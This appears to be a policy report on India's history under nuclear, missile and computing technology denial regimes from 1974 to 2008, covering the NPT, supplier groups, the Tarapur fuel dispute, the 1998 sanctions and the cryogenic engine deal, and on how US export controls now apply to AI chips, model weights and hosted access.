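# India's experience of technology denial and its response to AI export controls

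## What are technology denial regimes, and why did India stand outside them?

A technology denial regime is an arrangement in which supplier states, alone or together, withhold a technology from chosen countries. India has encountered such regimes mostly as a buyer. At times between 1974 and 2008, it could not get foreign nuclear, rocket and computing technology, and some of the groups that had kept it out later admitted it by exception. The United States has since begun to restrict exports of AI chips and AI models, and other governments have drafted many of the international rules for AI. It is hard to judge how far the older experience shapes New Delhi's response to the newer restrictions without knowing how governments withhold technology and how India came to be denied it.

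Most of the goods in question are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A rocket that can put a weather satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. Supplier governments therefore seldom ban such goods for everyone. They ask who wants the item and how it will be used, and they can refuse the export.

### How an export control works

The American system matters most for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, runs it for dual-use goods. The bureau's short guide sets out four questions that an exporter has to answer: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). The bureau keeps a control list that gives each entry a code and a technical description, and a chart matches the codes against countries. Some foreign organisations may receive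 nothing, and others may receive goods only under licence. The best-known register of restricted recipients is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. An ordinary office computer that is not on the control list can still need a licence if the buyer is a listed laboratory, even though a nearby bank could buy the same machine without one.

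If the answers point to a restriction, the seller must apply for an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item abroad. Only a small share of American exports needs one, according to an older guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Officials still processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days on each, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*.

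Officials can also check the buyer. They may visit before granting the licence, or after the goods arrive, to see whether the item is where it should be and is being used as the buyer promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how a specialist in the bureau picks a shipment that looks risky, and an officer visits the site and recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified. An unfavourable rating puts the buyer on a watch list and should start an investigation. If the officer could not find the buyer, or the buyer refused to let the officer in, the buyer also goes on the watch list, and the specialist nominates it for a separate list of unverified parties.

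Governments learn little from these checks about what happens after a sale. The bureau completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, only 54 of them before shipment. The auditors reviewed 676 earlier checks connected with Russia and Belarus and found that 94, about one in seven, had ended as unverified. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, another went back five years, and none formally assessed risk before choosing what to check.

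American export controls also rely heavily on penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page lists the maximum for a criminal violation as 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. In January 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The bureau can also take away a company's export privileges, which bars other firms from joining it in any transaction under the regulations. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American manufacturer of chip-making equipment, for exports to an organisation on the Entity List.

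With sums like these at stake, a cautious company may turn down a sale that the government would have allowed. In *Export Controls*, a memo for the Council on Foreign Relations, Bhandari put American trade with India under the bureau's licences at less than $200 million a year, and suspected that many companies never apply because they expect trouble. Bhandari also noted that most high-tech goods bound for India need no licence. Either explanation could account for the low figure, so it doesn't show how much trade the system deters.

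### The treaty and its cut-off date

The export controls described so far are those of one government, so a buyer whom Washington refuses can try Paris or Moscow. The response to this problem that mattered most for India came from nuclear suppliers, who based it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had refused to sign.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It divides states into two classes, nuclear-weapon states and all others. Article IX, as published in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that condition, China with a test in October 1964, little more than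 two years before the cutoff. India could not qualify because it first tested in 1974.

Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand their weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise never to make or acquire such weapons, and under Article III they accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspection of all of a country's nuclear facilities, not only those that use imported items, later became known as full-scope safeguards. Nuclear-weapon states have no comparable duty. In return, all members get a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and under Article VI they all undertake to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, with no deadline. An amendment needs the votes of all the nuclear-weapon states among the members, so any one of the five can block a change to the cutoff date for nuclear-weapon status.

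India's refusal to join the treaty spared it a general duty to open its own facilities to inspection, but the treaty still limited what members could sell it. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material or specialised nuclear equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. The treaty classifies states by when they first tested a nuclear device, whether or not they have signed, so every supplier that joined had to treat India as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

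Other countries shared India's doubts. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to a legal reprint, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). A list of votes printed by the IAEA at the time shows that India abstained, along with France, Brazil, Argentina and Spain.

The fullest statement of the Indian case came thirty years later in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Jaswant Singh was then senior adviser on defence and foreign affairs to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, and India had just carried out five nuclear tests. The essay makes two arguments.

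One reason India stood outside was security. India fought a war with China in 1962, China tested a bomb two years later, and a war with Pakistan followed in 1965. Indian leaders sought a guarantee of protection from other countries and got none. If India had renounced nuclear weapons in 1968, it would have done so next to a hostile nuclear power, with no ally bound to help.

Singh's other argument concerns equality. He wrote that India would accept a world in which nobody had nuclear weapons, and had called for a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965, but would not accept an arbitrary division into haves and have-nots. The division at first looked temporary because the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, but in May 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In Singh's view, that decision permanently legitimized the five nuclear arsenals and left India no reason to hold back.

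Singh's phrase "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" covered both the treaty and the countries that had given up the bomb while relying on another country's. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the members of the Western alliance had American protection. By Singh's reckoning, only Africa and southern Asia had neither weapons that the treaty recognised nor a nuclear-armed protector. This is a better argument than the slogan suggests, since it explains why India could see a serious security risk in a promise that Japan could make with little risk.

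Singh was also writing to justify tests that his own government had just ordered, and to defend a decision that others had made in 1968. He himself writes that Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri, who died in 1966, had begun to look into an underground nuclear explosion, so some Indian leaders wanted to keep the option open before there was any treaty to object to. India had reasons of both principle and interest to stay out of the treaty, and the essay does not show which counted for more. Singh's objection to the treaty also has an obvious reply. Moving each new country into the upper class once it had tested would have rewarded testing, which a fixed date at least avoids.

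### Four groups of suppliers

The treaty left members to work out which goods it covered and on what terms to sell them. Suppliers did this in informal groups, and later formed similar groups to deal with other weapons. Four of these groups are relevant to this report.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agrees common rules for exports of nuclear goods and of dual-use goods with nuclear applications. India's nuclear test of May 1974 prompted its creation in 1975, as the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* recounts from American records. The Australia Group first met in June 1985, after UN investigators had found that Iraq was using chemical weapons made partly from ingredients bought through ordinary trade. According to the Australia Group, its lists now also cover biological agents and the equipment to produce chemical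 or biological weapons.

Seven industrial powers set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to coordinate limits on exports of missile and rocket technology. Its strictest rules cover rockets and drones that can carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres, including space launch vehicles. Members are to presume refusal whatever the buyer's purpose, so civilian space programmes are not exempt. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which became operational in 1996, covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods, with separate categories for electronics and computers. According to its own history, it replaced a Cold War committee that had kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. India did not help found either regime, nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) or the Australia Group, though it later joined all except the NSG.

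None of these groups has its own treaty, and none issues or refuses licences. Each government makes those decisions under its own law. In all four groups, members work from a shared list and exchange information, including about refusals. If one MTCR member refuses an order for a rocket part and notifies the rest, another member that receives the same order must consult the first before selling. The buyer therefore cannot count on playing one supplier against another. The NSG, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus, so a single member can block a change to the rules.

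*A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami's paper from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, sorts past cases by how tightly suppliers held the supply chain and how well they cooperated. Nuclear technology scored high on both, and Goswami judged denial there the most effective. Supercomputers came from few places, but their suppliers cooperated less, which left room for evasion. Suppliers of the materials covered by the Australia Group cooperated well, but there were too many sources. These ratings are one analyst's judgement, and Goswami measured neither factor. For AI, the scheme implies that a few governments can do a lot to restrict access if they agree, because very few factories make the most advanced chips.

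The Nuclear Suppliers Group rejects the charge of discrimination. Its members must give the same assurances as outsiders when they import, and almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes closed to inspectors. This is a fair answer to the claim that the refusals were arbitrary, because a country could remove the obstacle by letting inspectors in. But it does not answer Singh's complaint about rank, because no concession India made after 1967 could have changed its class under the treaty.

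India has since come to value such groups. Bhandari argued that New Delhi prefers their rules to recent American controls because the groups restrict items without naming target countries. That suits India's stated aim of strategic autonomy, or making its own choices without depending on any one power. The preference is a little surprising because India was once the main example of how a neutral rule can affect very few states.

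### Chips, weights and hosted access

AI gives governments three different things to control, and a refusal works differently for each.

The first is the chip. AI systems need large amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run them, which comes mostly from specialised chips. An AI chip does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time, and a big data centre holds many thousands of such chips. For export purposes, a chip is much like a machine tool. An official can stop it at the border, but once it has crossed, it can run without the seller's consent. The supplying government can send inspectors, punish a seller who broke the rules and refuse the next order, but it has no simple way to recover the chip. Border controls also sometimes fail. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through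 companies in Southeast Asia, a case that the Bureau of Industry and Security has described as its largest involving semiconductor smuggling.

Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that an AI system acquires in training and that determine its answers. Anyone who has the file containing them and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. Training can be very expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing, so control depends on keeping the file secret and requiring a licence to send it abroad. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as several companies do, no government can recall the copies. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States issued in January 2025 and dropped that May, covered weights as well as chips.

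Most people who use a leading model never receive either. They have hosted access instead. A user in Bengaluru sends a question over the internet, the provider runs the model in a data centre that may be on another continent, and only the answer comes back. Because the provider handles each request as it arrives, it can cut off a single customer or a whole country within minutes, without intercepting shipments or inspecting sites.

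The American government used this lever in June 2026. It directed Anthropic, an American AI company, to prevent foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company took both offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, discussed the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). But American rules have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so nationality could matter even when nothing left American soil.

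The effect of a cut-off on a buyer depends on whether it relies on chips, downloaded model weights or hosted access. A country that loses its supply of chips keeps the ones it has installed, but gradually falls behind as newer ones come out elsewhere. A country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running that version. Customers with hosted access lose the service the same day, and whatever they built on it stops working unless they have another model ready to replace it.

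## What did the nuclear sanctions after 1974 and 1998 take from India?

India entered the 1970s with a nuclear programme developed with help from foreign suppliers. The American company General Electric had built the country's first nuclear power station at Tarapur, about 100 kilometres north of Bombay. Canada was helping with the second, in Rajasthan, and had already supplied a research reactor called CIRUS at Trombay, on the edge of Bombay. When suppliers pulled out after 1974, CIRUS was already running and needed little from abroad, but Tarapur needed a continuing supply of foreign fuel to make electricity.

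### The 1974 test and the promise of peaceful use

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the desert near Pokhran, in Rajasthan. The plutonium had formed in the uranium fuel of CIRUS, a reactor supplied by Canada, and Indian chemists had separated it from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing. The United States supplied the reactor's heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Both countries had attached weak inspection terms, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified American papers.

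Both had also asked India to promise peaceful use, but neither promise mentioned explosions. India undertook to ensure that the Canadian reactor and anything it produced would be used for "peaceful purposes only", a phrase Abraham and Ramana quote from the agreement. In 1956 it gave a similar undertaking for the heavy water, according to *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), Schneider's cable from the American embassy in New Delhi on the day of the test.

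India called its test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", the kind that might dig a harbour or break up rock around a gas field. The idea was respectable at the time. American engineers had tried it, and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered members without nuclear weapons the benefits of such explosions, provided that a nuclear-weapon state carried them out. But a device for digging harbours works the same way as a bomb. The State Department had told India this in late 1970, adding that a test would be incompatible with the two countries' nuclear agreements. Pierre Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, also warned India directly against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

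India therefore knew how its suppliers read the contracts. In February 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau listed the likely loss of foreign help among India's reasons not to test. George Perkovich, a historian of the Indian programme whom the National Security Archive quotes, conjectures that work on the components began that spring and that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved final preparations in September. India still had a fair legal argument that a supplier cannot narrow a signed contract by later announcing its own interpretation, but that argument gave it little reason to expect the supplies to continue.

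Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the 1974 test and ended it permanently in 1976, when the second Rajasthan reactor was still unfinished. The Soviet Union had tried to discourage the test but did not criticise it afterwards, and it replaced some of what Canada had withdrawn. The United States reacted more slowly. By the summer of 1976, according to *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* (Sarkar, 2019), President Gerald Ford's administration could no longer deny that India might have used American materials in the test.

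### Common rules for suppliers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975 with meetings in London of seven governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union. It had 15 members by 1978, when the IAEA published the group's guidelines. The guidelines directly addressed India's argument about peaceful explosions by requiring buyers to promise that nothing they imported would go into a nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. They also contained a "trigger list" of items that members could export only under inspection, and they urged restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel.

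They did not require full-scope safeguards, so India could still legally import a reactor for one site and keep inspectors out of another. Sarkar (2018), in *Whack-A-Mole*, judges that Ford and his successor, Jimmy Carter, had only partial success in restraining France and West Germany, which had commercial and strategic reasons to sell nuclear technology to countries such as Pakistan, Brazil and India. France did renegotiate its contracts with India in these years, at first because it feared being implicated in the 1974 test.

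The group closed this gap in 1992. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty whose declared sites had passed inspection. The suppliers then agreed to sell reactors, fuel and other trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted full-scope safeguards. India had done nothing new to provoke this, but the condition shut it out almost completely, because it would not open some of its reactors to inspectors while it wanted to keep the option of building weapons.

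The rule exempted contracts that governments had already signed, so Russia could build two 1,000-megawatt reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India, under a 1988 agreement. India had almost no legal supplier of new reactors or uranium until the 2008 waiver.

### The fuel for Tarapur

At Tarapur, unlike in Rajasthan, India had a long-term contract for fuel and had kept to its terms at the station. General Electric won the job in a global tender and built two reactors of 210 megawatts each, which began commercial operation in October 1969, according to Business India (1993). They ran on uranium enriched to 2.4 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, against 0.7 per cent in nature. India had no plant that could enrich uranium on the scale needed. The United States was to supply the fuel under a 30-year agreement of 1963.

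The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter signed in March 1978, changed the terms of the Tarapur contract halfway through. It made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, including those with existing contracts, and gave them about two years to comply. Inspectors already had access to Tarapur, so for India the new condition meant opening its other plants, most of which had nothing to do with the American contract.

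Deliveries slowed even before the Act passed. The Indian government told the Lok Sabha (1978), the lower house of parliament, that Washington had held back a consignment while Congress considered the bill. Carter had promised the fuel in a speech to parliament that January, and on 26 January his administration had recommended a licence for 7.6 tonnes. When Prime Minister Morarji Desai visited Washington in June, Carter pledged "every effort consistent with American law" to maintain supplies, as ThePrint recounts. That condition weakened the pledge, because American law was now the obstacle. The administration hoped Desai would accept full-scope safeguards, but he did not.

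The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American licensing body, refused the next two applications in May 1980. Carter overruled it in June with an order authorising 39,718 kilograms of fuel and some replacement parts, which he explained to Congress in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980). The Indian power station's fuel now depended on Congress, which could stop the sale only if both chambers voted against it. The House of Representatives did so by 298 votes to 98. On 24 September, six weeks before an American election, the Senate let the shipment go ahead by 48 votes to 46, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

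Despite this rescue, P. V. Narasimha Rao, then foreign minister, told the Rajya Sabha (1982), parliament's upper house, in October 1982 that the United States was unable to supply Tarapur's fuel under the 1963 agreement. Washington had proposed in July that France take over, and the first French fuel arrived in May 1983. The arrangement gave India uranium without opening its other plants to inspection, and it spared the American administration another fight in Congress. American conditions remained, however. In the mid-1980s the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* described enrichment for Tarapur as still taking place under the agreement between India and the United States.

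An embargo on spare parts also caused severe difficulty at the station, according to Business India. When India urgently requested components in 1983, a group of American senators responded with a resolution pointing out that India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One of them was John Glenn of Ohio, who sponsored the amendment under which the United States sanctioned India in 1998.

France stopped supplying fuel when the agreement expired in October 1993. Down To Earth reported in *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) that some officials in India's Department of Atomic Energy, which runs the nuclear programme, thought the decision was a ploy to make India sign the treaty. China sent fuel in 1995, and Russia did in 2001 over the objections of most other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

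India thus kept Tarapur running by changing suppliers. The loss of electricity was fairly small, since the two reactors had a combined capacity of only 420 megawatts. The greater damage was to India's confidence in foreign contracts. American legislators could correctly reply that the 1974 test had changed the circumstances first, and that no country gives up the right to amend its export laws, but this would do little to reassure a future buyer who needs deliveries for 30 years.

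### What the Glenn Amendment required

India tested five more devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and this time its government said openly that they were weapons. *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett 2001), a report for Congress, explains that the Glenn Amendment, whose first version dates from 1977, obliged the US president to impose sanctions on any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device. The law used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of such a state, which again included India because it had not tested a device before January 1967. The president could delay the sanctions for 30 days but could not waive them without new legislation, and the law had no procedure for ending them. President Bill Clinton imposed them on 13 May without using the delay, the first time anyone had invoked the law.

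It required the United States to:

- end aid, apart from humanitarian help and food
- end arms sales and military finance
- refuse government credit and guarantees
- oppose loans to India from bodies such as the World Bank
- stop American banks lending to the Indian government
- block exports of specified dual-use goods.

The United States held less than 18 per cent of the votes at the World Bank, so it needed allies to block loans to India. In June 1998 the Group of Eight, which included Russia, agreed to postpone loans for anything beyond basic human needs. Fourteen countries also suspended their own aid, according to *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere 1999), though only Japan's contribution was large.

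| Money or trade affected in India | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the World Bank and similar bodies | $1.17 billion | Grimmett |
| Japanese development loans | $1.2 billion | Morrow and Carriere |
| American exports awaiting Export-Import Bank support | about $500 million | Morrow and Carriere |
| German development aid | $168 million | Morrow and Carriere |
| Swedish aid | $119 million | Morrow and Carriere |
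| American aid | $51.3 million | Morrow and Carriere |

The United States was the only country to add new dual-use export controls, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *India and Pakistan*. It first denied everyone in India any item that it controlled for nuclear or missile reasons. In November 1998 the Commerce Department put 40 Indian organizations on the Entity List. With their subsidiaries, they numbered about 240, according to the India Environment Portal's *Unpleasant move* (1998).

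The rules depended on the type of buyer. Government laboratories in the nuclear and missile programmes were barred from buying almost everything, including ordinary goods on no control list. The exception was parts to keep American airliners safe. Sanctioned private companies faced the same ban, but could ask to continue existing business unrelated to nuclear or missile work. Military bodies lost access only to goods on the control list.

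### What the 1998 sanctions cost

The export ban covered little trade that had previously needed a licence. Licences for the sanctioned items were worth less than $10 million in the year before the tests. But the Entity List also covered goods that Indian companies had been buying without a licence, and the U.S. Commerce Department could not say how much those were worth. Its trade figures show that American exports of industrial machinery to India fell by a quarter, from $711 million in the first eight months of 1997 to $529 million in the same months of 1998. The sanctions can explain only part of that fall, because the first four months of 1998 came before the tests and much of Asia was in a financial crisis.

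The Indian government estimated that the sanctions cost the economy as a whole about $1.5 billion in 1998, while a trade model put the cost at $320 million, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999). Even the higher figure was well under half a per cent of India's national income at the time. The commission called the effect "relatively minimal". Several American companies also told it that customers now saw them as unreliable suppliers.

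Morrow and Carriere looked at capital flows and found a somewhat larger effect. Net inflows in April to June 1998 were about $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier. India made up the shortfall by selling more than $4 billion of bonds to Indians living abroad. Between the tests and the end of the year, the Bombay stock market fell 27 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in the rest of Asia. Morrow and Carriere blame most of that fall on the government's economic policy, but share prices also moved on news about the sanctions, dropping when Washington announced the details in June and jumping when the Senate voted to soften the sanctions in July. They concluded that the effect was "marginal—but not negligible".

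Timing also helped India, because the World Bank pays out a project loan over four to eight years and a freeze on new loans barely reduced the money arriving in 1998. Several years of sanctions would have hurt more. When the sanctions ended, the finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, said they "had no meaning" for the economy "except for certain defense supplies", the Arms Control Association reported. Sinha had good reason to play down the damage, but American figures largely support his claim. The exception he made for defense supplies is important because advanced equipment was harder to replace than credit.

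### Why the sanctions ended

Congress first eased the sanctions to help American farmers. Pakistan, which had tested its own nuclear devices two weeks after India and faced the same sanctions, was about to buy wheat, and in July 1998 Congress exempted food credits a day before the tender closed. That October it let the president waive many of the financial measures for a year, and Clinton did so. In October 1999 Congress removed the time limit and criticized the controls on nearly 300 Indian and Pakistani organizations as too broad. The Commerce Department removed 51 Indian names from the Entity List in March 2000.

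President George W. Bush waived the remaining sanctions on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The United States urgently needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and had to keep some parity in how it treated the two countries (Rennack 2002, *India and Pakistan*). Bush's officials had signalled for months that they wanted to lift the sanctions on India, so the attacks hastened a decision that was already likely. India had given little in return. It had declared a halt to testing, but it had not signed the test-ban treaty as Washington had asked, and it kept its weapons.

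The rule that carried out Bush's waiver, the Bureau of Export Administration's *India and Pakistan* (2001), left four Indian entries on the Entity List: a missile manufacturer, some defence laboratories, parts of the space agency, and the main establishments of the Department of Atomic Energy, including civilian power stations. These organisations still needed a licence for every American item, though officials would now normally approve ordinary goods. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the laboratory at Trombay, came off the list only in January 2025. The waiver also did not change the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule, which did far more to limit India's supply of reactors and uranium.

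### Reactors promised and reactors built

In 1984 the Department of Atomic Energy announced that India would have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. It had about 2,700 in 2000 and about 4,100 in 2008. Critics cited in *Whither Nuclear Power* (2006) said nuclear plants made up only 3 per cent of the country's generating capacity in 2006.

Indian reactors were also small. Most could produce about 220 megawatts, against an international norm of 1,000 to 1,500, according to Firstpost's *India is waking up from nuclear energy dream*. A small reactor still needs its own control room, crew and safety systems, so each unit of electricity tends to cost more. Indian planners understood this early. Vikram Sarabhai, who headed the programme until 1971, wanted to add a station of about 500 megawatts every year from 1972–73. The first reactor of that size, Tarapur 4, started up in 2005, according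 to RUPE (2010), an Indian research group.

The first reactors that India had to finish or build without Canada took a long time. The second Rajasthan unit and the first one near Madras each took 13 years, and the first at Narora, in northern India, took 14. These delays fit the claim that the cut-off harmed India's nuclear programme, because Indian companies had to learn to make large components that they would otherwise have imported. Tarapur 4 later took between five and six years, while the restrictions were still in force.

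The clearest loss came last, when India ran short of uranium. Its ore is poor, and by the mid-2000s its mines could not supply enough for the reactors it had built. The reactors' load factor, which is the electricity they produced as a share of what they could produce at full power all year, fell from about 90 per cent in 2002–03 to about 50 per cent in 2008–09. On a fleet of 4,100 megawatts, that is like shutting seven of the standard 220-megawatt reactors. Imported uranium would have prevented most of this loss, but the suppliers' rule kept it out. The government also contributed to the shortage by being slow to open new mines, partly because of local opposition.

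India could run reactors at all because it had mastered most of the steps itself. The heavy-water design it had learned from Canada burns natural uranium, so India did not need to buy enriched fuel for it. Engineers enlarged the design from 220 megawatts to 540 and then to 700, and connected the first 700-megawatt unit to the grid in January 2021. The American list of 2001 includes India's other facilities, among them reactors, fuel reprocessing and enrichment plants, and heavy-water plants with the ammonia works beside them. Some of this work predated the sanctions. An American spy satellite photographed the reprocessing plant at Trombay in February 1966, eight years before the first test.

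Some delays also began before the sanctions. Sarabhai admitted in 1970 that the programme had "slipped badly in relation to targets". RUPE adds that the department set its goal of 10,000 megawatts ten years after the Canadian withdrawal, and that an official committee still thought it feasible in 1989. Since planners already knew about the restrictions, these can hardly explain the whole shortfall. The planners did not know that the 1992 rule was coming, but their plan relied mainly on reactors that India meant to build itself.

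The targets may not have been serious forecasts either. The India Forum (2019), drawing on the physicist M. V. Ramana, describes unrealistic targets as a way for the atomic establishment to stay important to politicians. If so, measuring the harm from denial against those targets exaggerates it. Other countries are a better comparison, and many of them had stopped building reactors too. *India's Nuclear Energy Program* notes that the world's nuclear capacity levelled off by about 1990. The United States and Germany were among the countries that stopped, though no suppliers' group was denying them technology.

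Ramana (2006), in *Nuclear Power in India*, predicted that nuclear power would not become a major source of electricity for decades, even if nuclear trade reopened. The record since the waiver has so far supported that prediction. In 2004 the government aimed for 20,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020, and in 2007 Prime Minister Manmohan Singh hoped that foreign cooperation could double that figure. In 2021 India had 6,780 megawatts, according to ORF, an Indian think tank.

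## What happened when India tried to buy rocket engines and supercomputers?

Although India tested no nuclear device between 1974 and 1998, American officials in those years also limited what it could buy for its rockets and its weather forecasters. India received seven Russian rocket engines and an American supercomputer, but not the knowledge of how to make the engines or unrestricted use of the computer. The popular account, in which Washington refused to sell and Indian engineers then built everything themselves, omits these deliveries.

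### Why India wanted a cryogenic stage

Most large communications satellites work from geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where they match the Earth's rotation and so appear fixed in the sky. By the early 1980s the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), the government's space agency, wanted to launch its own two-tonne satellites to that height, but the rocket it was then designing could not do so. Even improved versions of that rocket can carry only about 1,060 kilograms to the transfer orbit that leads there, according to the Indian magazine Frontline.

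A rocket has several stages, each with its own engine and propellant, and drops each stage when it is empty. The last stage travels almost all the way with the satellite, so any weight engineers save there can go to the satellite. A cryogenic stage burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives more push per kilogram than other common propellants. Hydrogen turns liquid only at about minus 253 degrees Celsius, so the pumps and valves must work in extreme cold close to a very hot flame. ISRO's engineers concluded that the simplest and cheapest way to lift a two-tonne satellite was to replace the top two stages of their existing design with one cryogenic stage. The new rocket became the Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV).

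India could have started work on cryogenic engines earlier. ISRO set up a small cryogenics team in 1971 but closed it a few years later. In the mid-1970s the French company SEP, which was already sharing another engine with ISRO, offered its cryogenic technology for just 10 million rupees. ISRO declined because it wanted its staff to concentrate on that first engine. A new team recommended developing an Indian cryogenic engine in 1983, and money for a test laboratory followed in 1986. ISRO then turned to buying the technology. Judging by other countries' experience, it expected to need about 15 years to develop the engine alone, but six if it bought the technology.

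Japan refused to sell, and talks over an American engine failed. The American company General Dynamics also made an offer, but India could not afford it, according to *Delayed Technology Transfer to Developing Countries in Strategic Sectors* (Prasad, Jishnu K and Girish Kumar R). Accounts of the French talks conflict. ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, said that France had asked for 8 billion rupees, which was too much. A marketing manager at SEP replied that the company had made no offer because the French government had refused clearance, and that it would reopen talks if India signed up to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Both accounts appear in a July 1992 news report archived by Sikh Heritage Education (1992). If the manager was right, India had already lost one supplier because of the MTCR.

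### The Glavkosmos contract and the sanctions of 1992

In January 1991 ISRO signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet Union's commercial space agency. Glavkosmos agreed to supply two finished stages and the technology to make more in India for 2.35 billion rupees, then about $128 million. ISRO could also buy three extra stages. Two months earlier the Indian government had approved the GSLV with an Indian engine and a first launch in 1995–96. ISRO now planned to fly the Soviet stage instead, and later an Indian copy of it.

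Also in November 1990, the United States amended its export laws to allow trade sanctions against organisations that breached the MTCR's limits. At least one ISRO official expected sanctions. S. Chandrashekhar, who worked in the launch vehicle office, later told the journalist Gopal Raj that they had been inevitable and that the failing Soviet Union could not have withstood American pressure. "No one in ISRO was willing to listen to me," he said in an interview quoted in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and Russia inherited the contract.

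The United States imposed sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos on 11 May 1992. For two years neither could receive American exports that needed a licence, sell anything to the United States or win American government contracts. Ending the deal could lead to a waiver, according to the State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992). The export ban probably had little effect on ISRO. According to another report kept by Sikh Heritage Education, a State Department spokeswoman said Washington had previously licensed fewer than half a dozen dual-use exports to the agency.

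Russia had much more to lose. According to *How US sabotaged Indai's space programme* (2023), an article in the Hindu nationalist weekly Organiser, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted for an amendment by Joe Biden, then a senator, to block American aid if the contract went ahead. Biden called the sale "dangerous". In June 1993 the Clinton administration threatened further sanctions. It also held out the prospect of "billions" in contracts, according to American officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993). The United States and Russia reached an agreement on 15 July. Russia could still ship some engines but would withhold the know-how and the production equipment.

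The next day a Russian official handed India's ambassador in Moscow a note saying that Glavkosmos could no longer transfer the technology. The note invoked the contract's force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from meeting its obligations.

### Was it missile technology?

The MTCR's text supported the American side. Its strictest category covers complete large rockets, their individual stages, and any liquid-fuel engine with a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. By Frontline's estimate, the Soviet engine's total impulse was about fifty times that threshold. Prasad and colleagues argue that the category did not cover the engine because it came as part of a stage, but the category covers stages too.

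India's better argument was that it wanted the engine for communications satellites. The guidelines state that they are not meant to impede national space programmes, provided those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Richard Boucher, a State Department spokesman, answered that intentions made no difference. Scherr's *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions* (1992) quotes him as saying, "There's no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes." He said governments therefore had to draw it by the type of technology.

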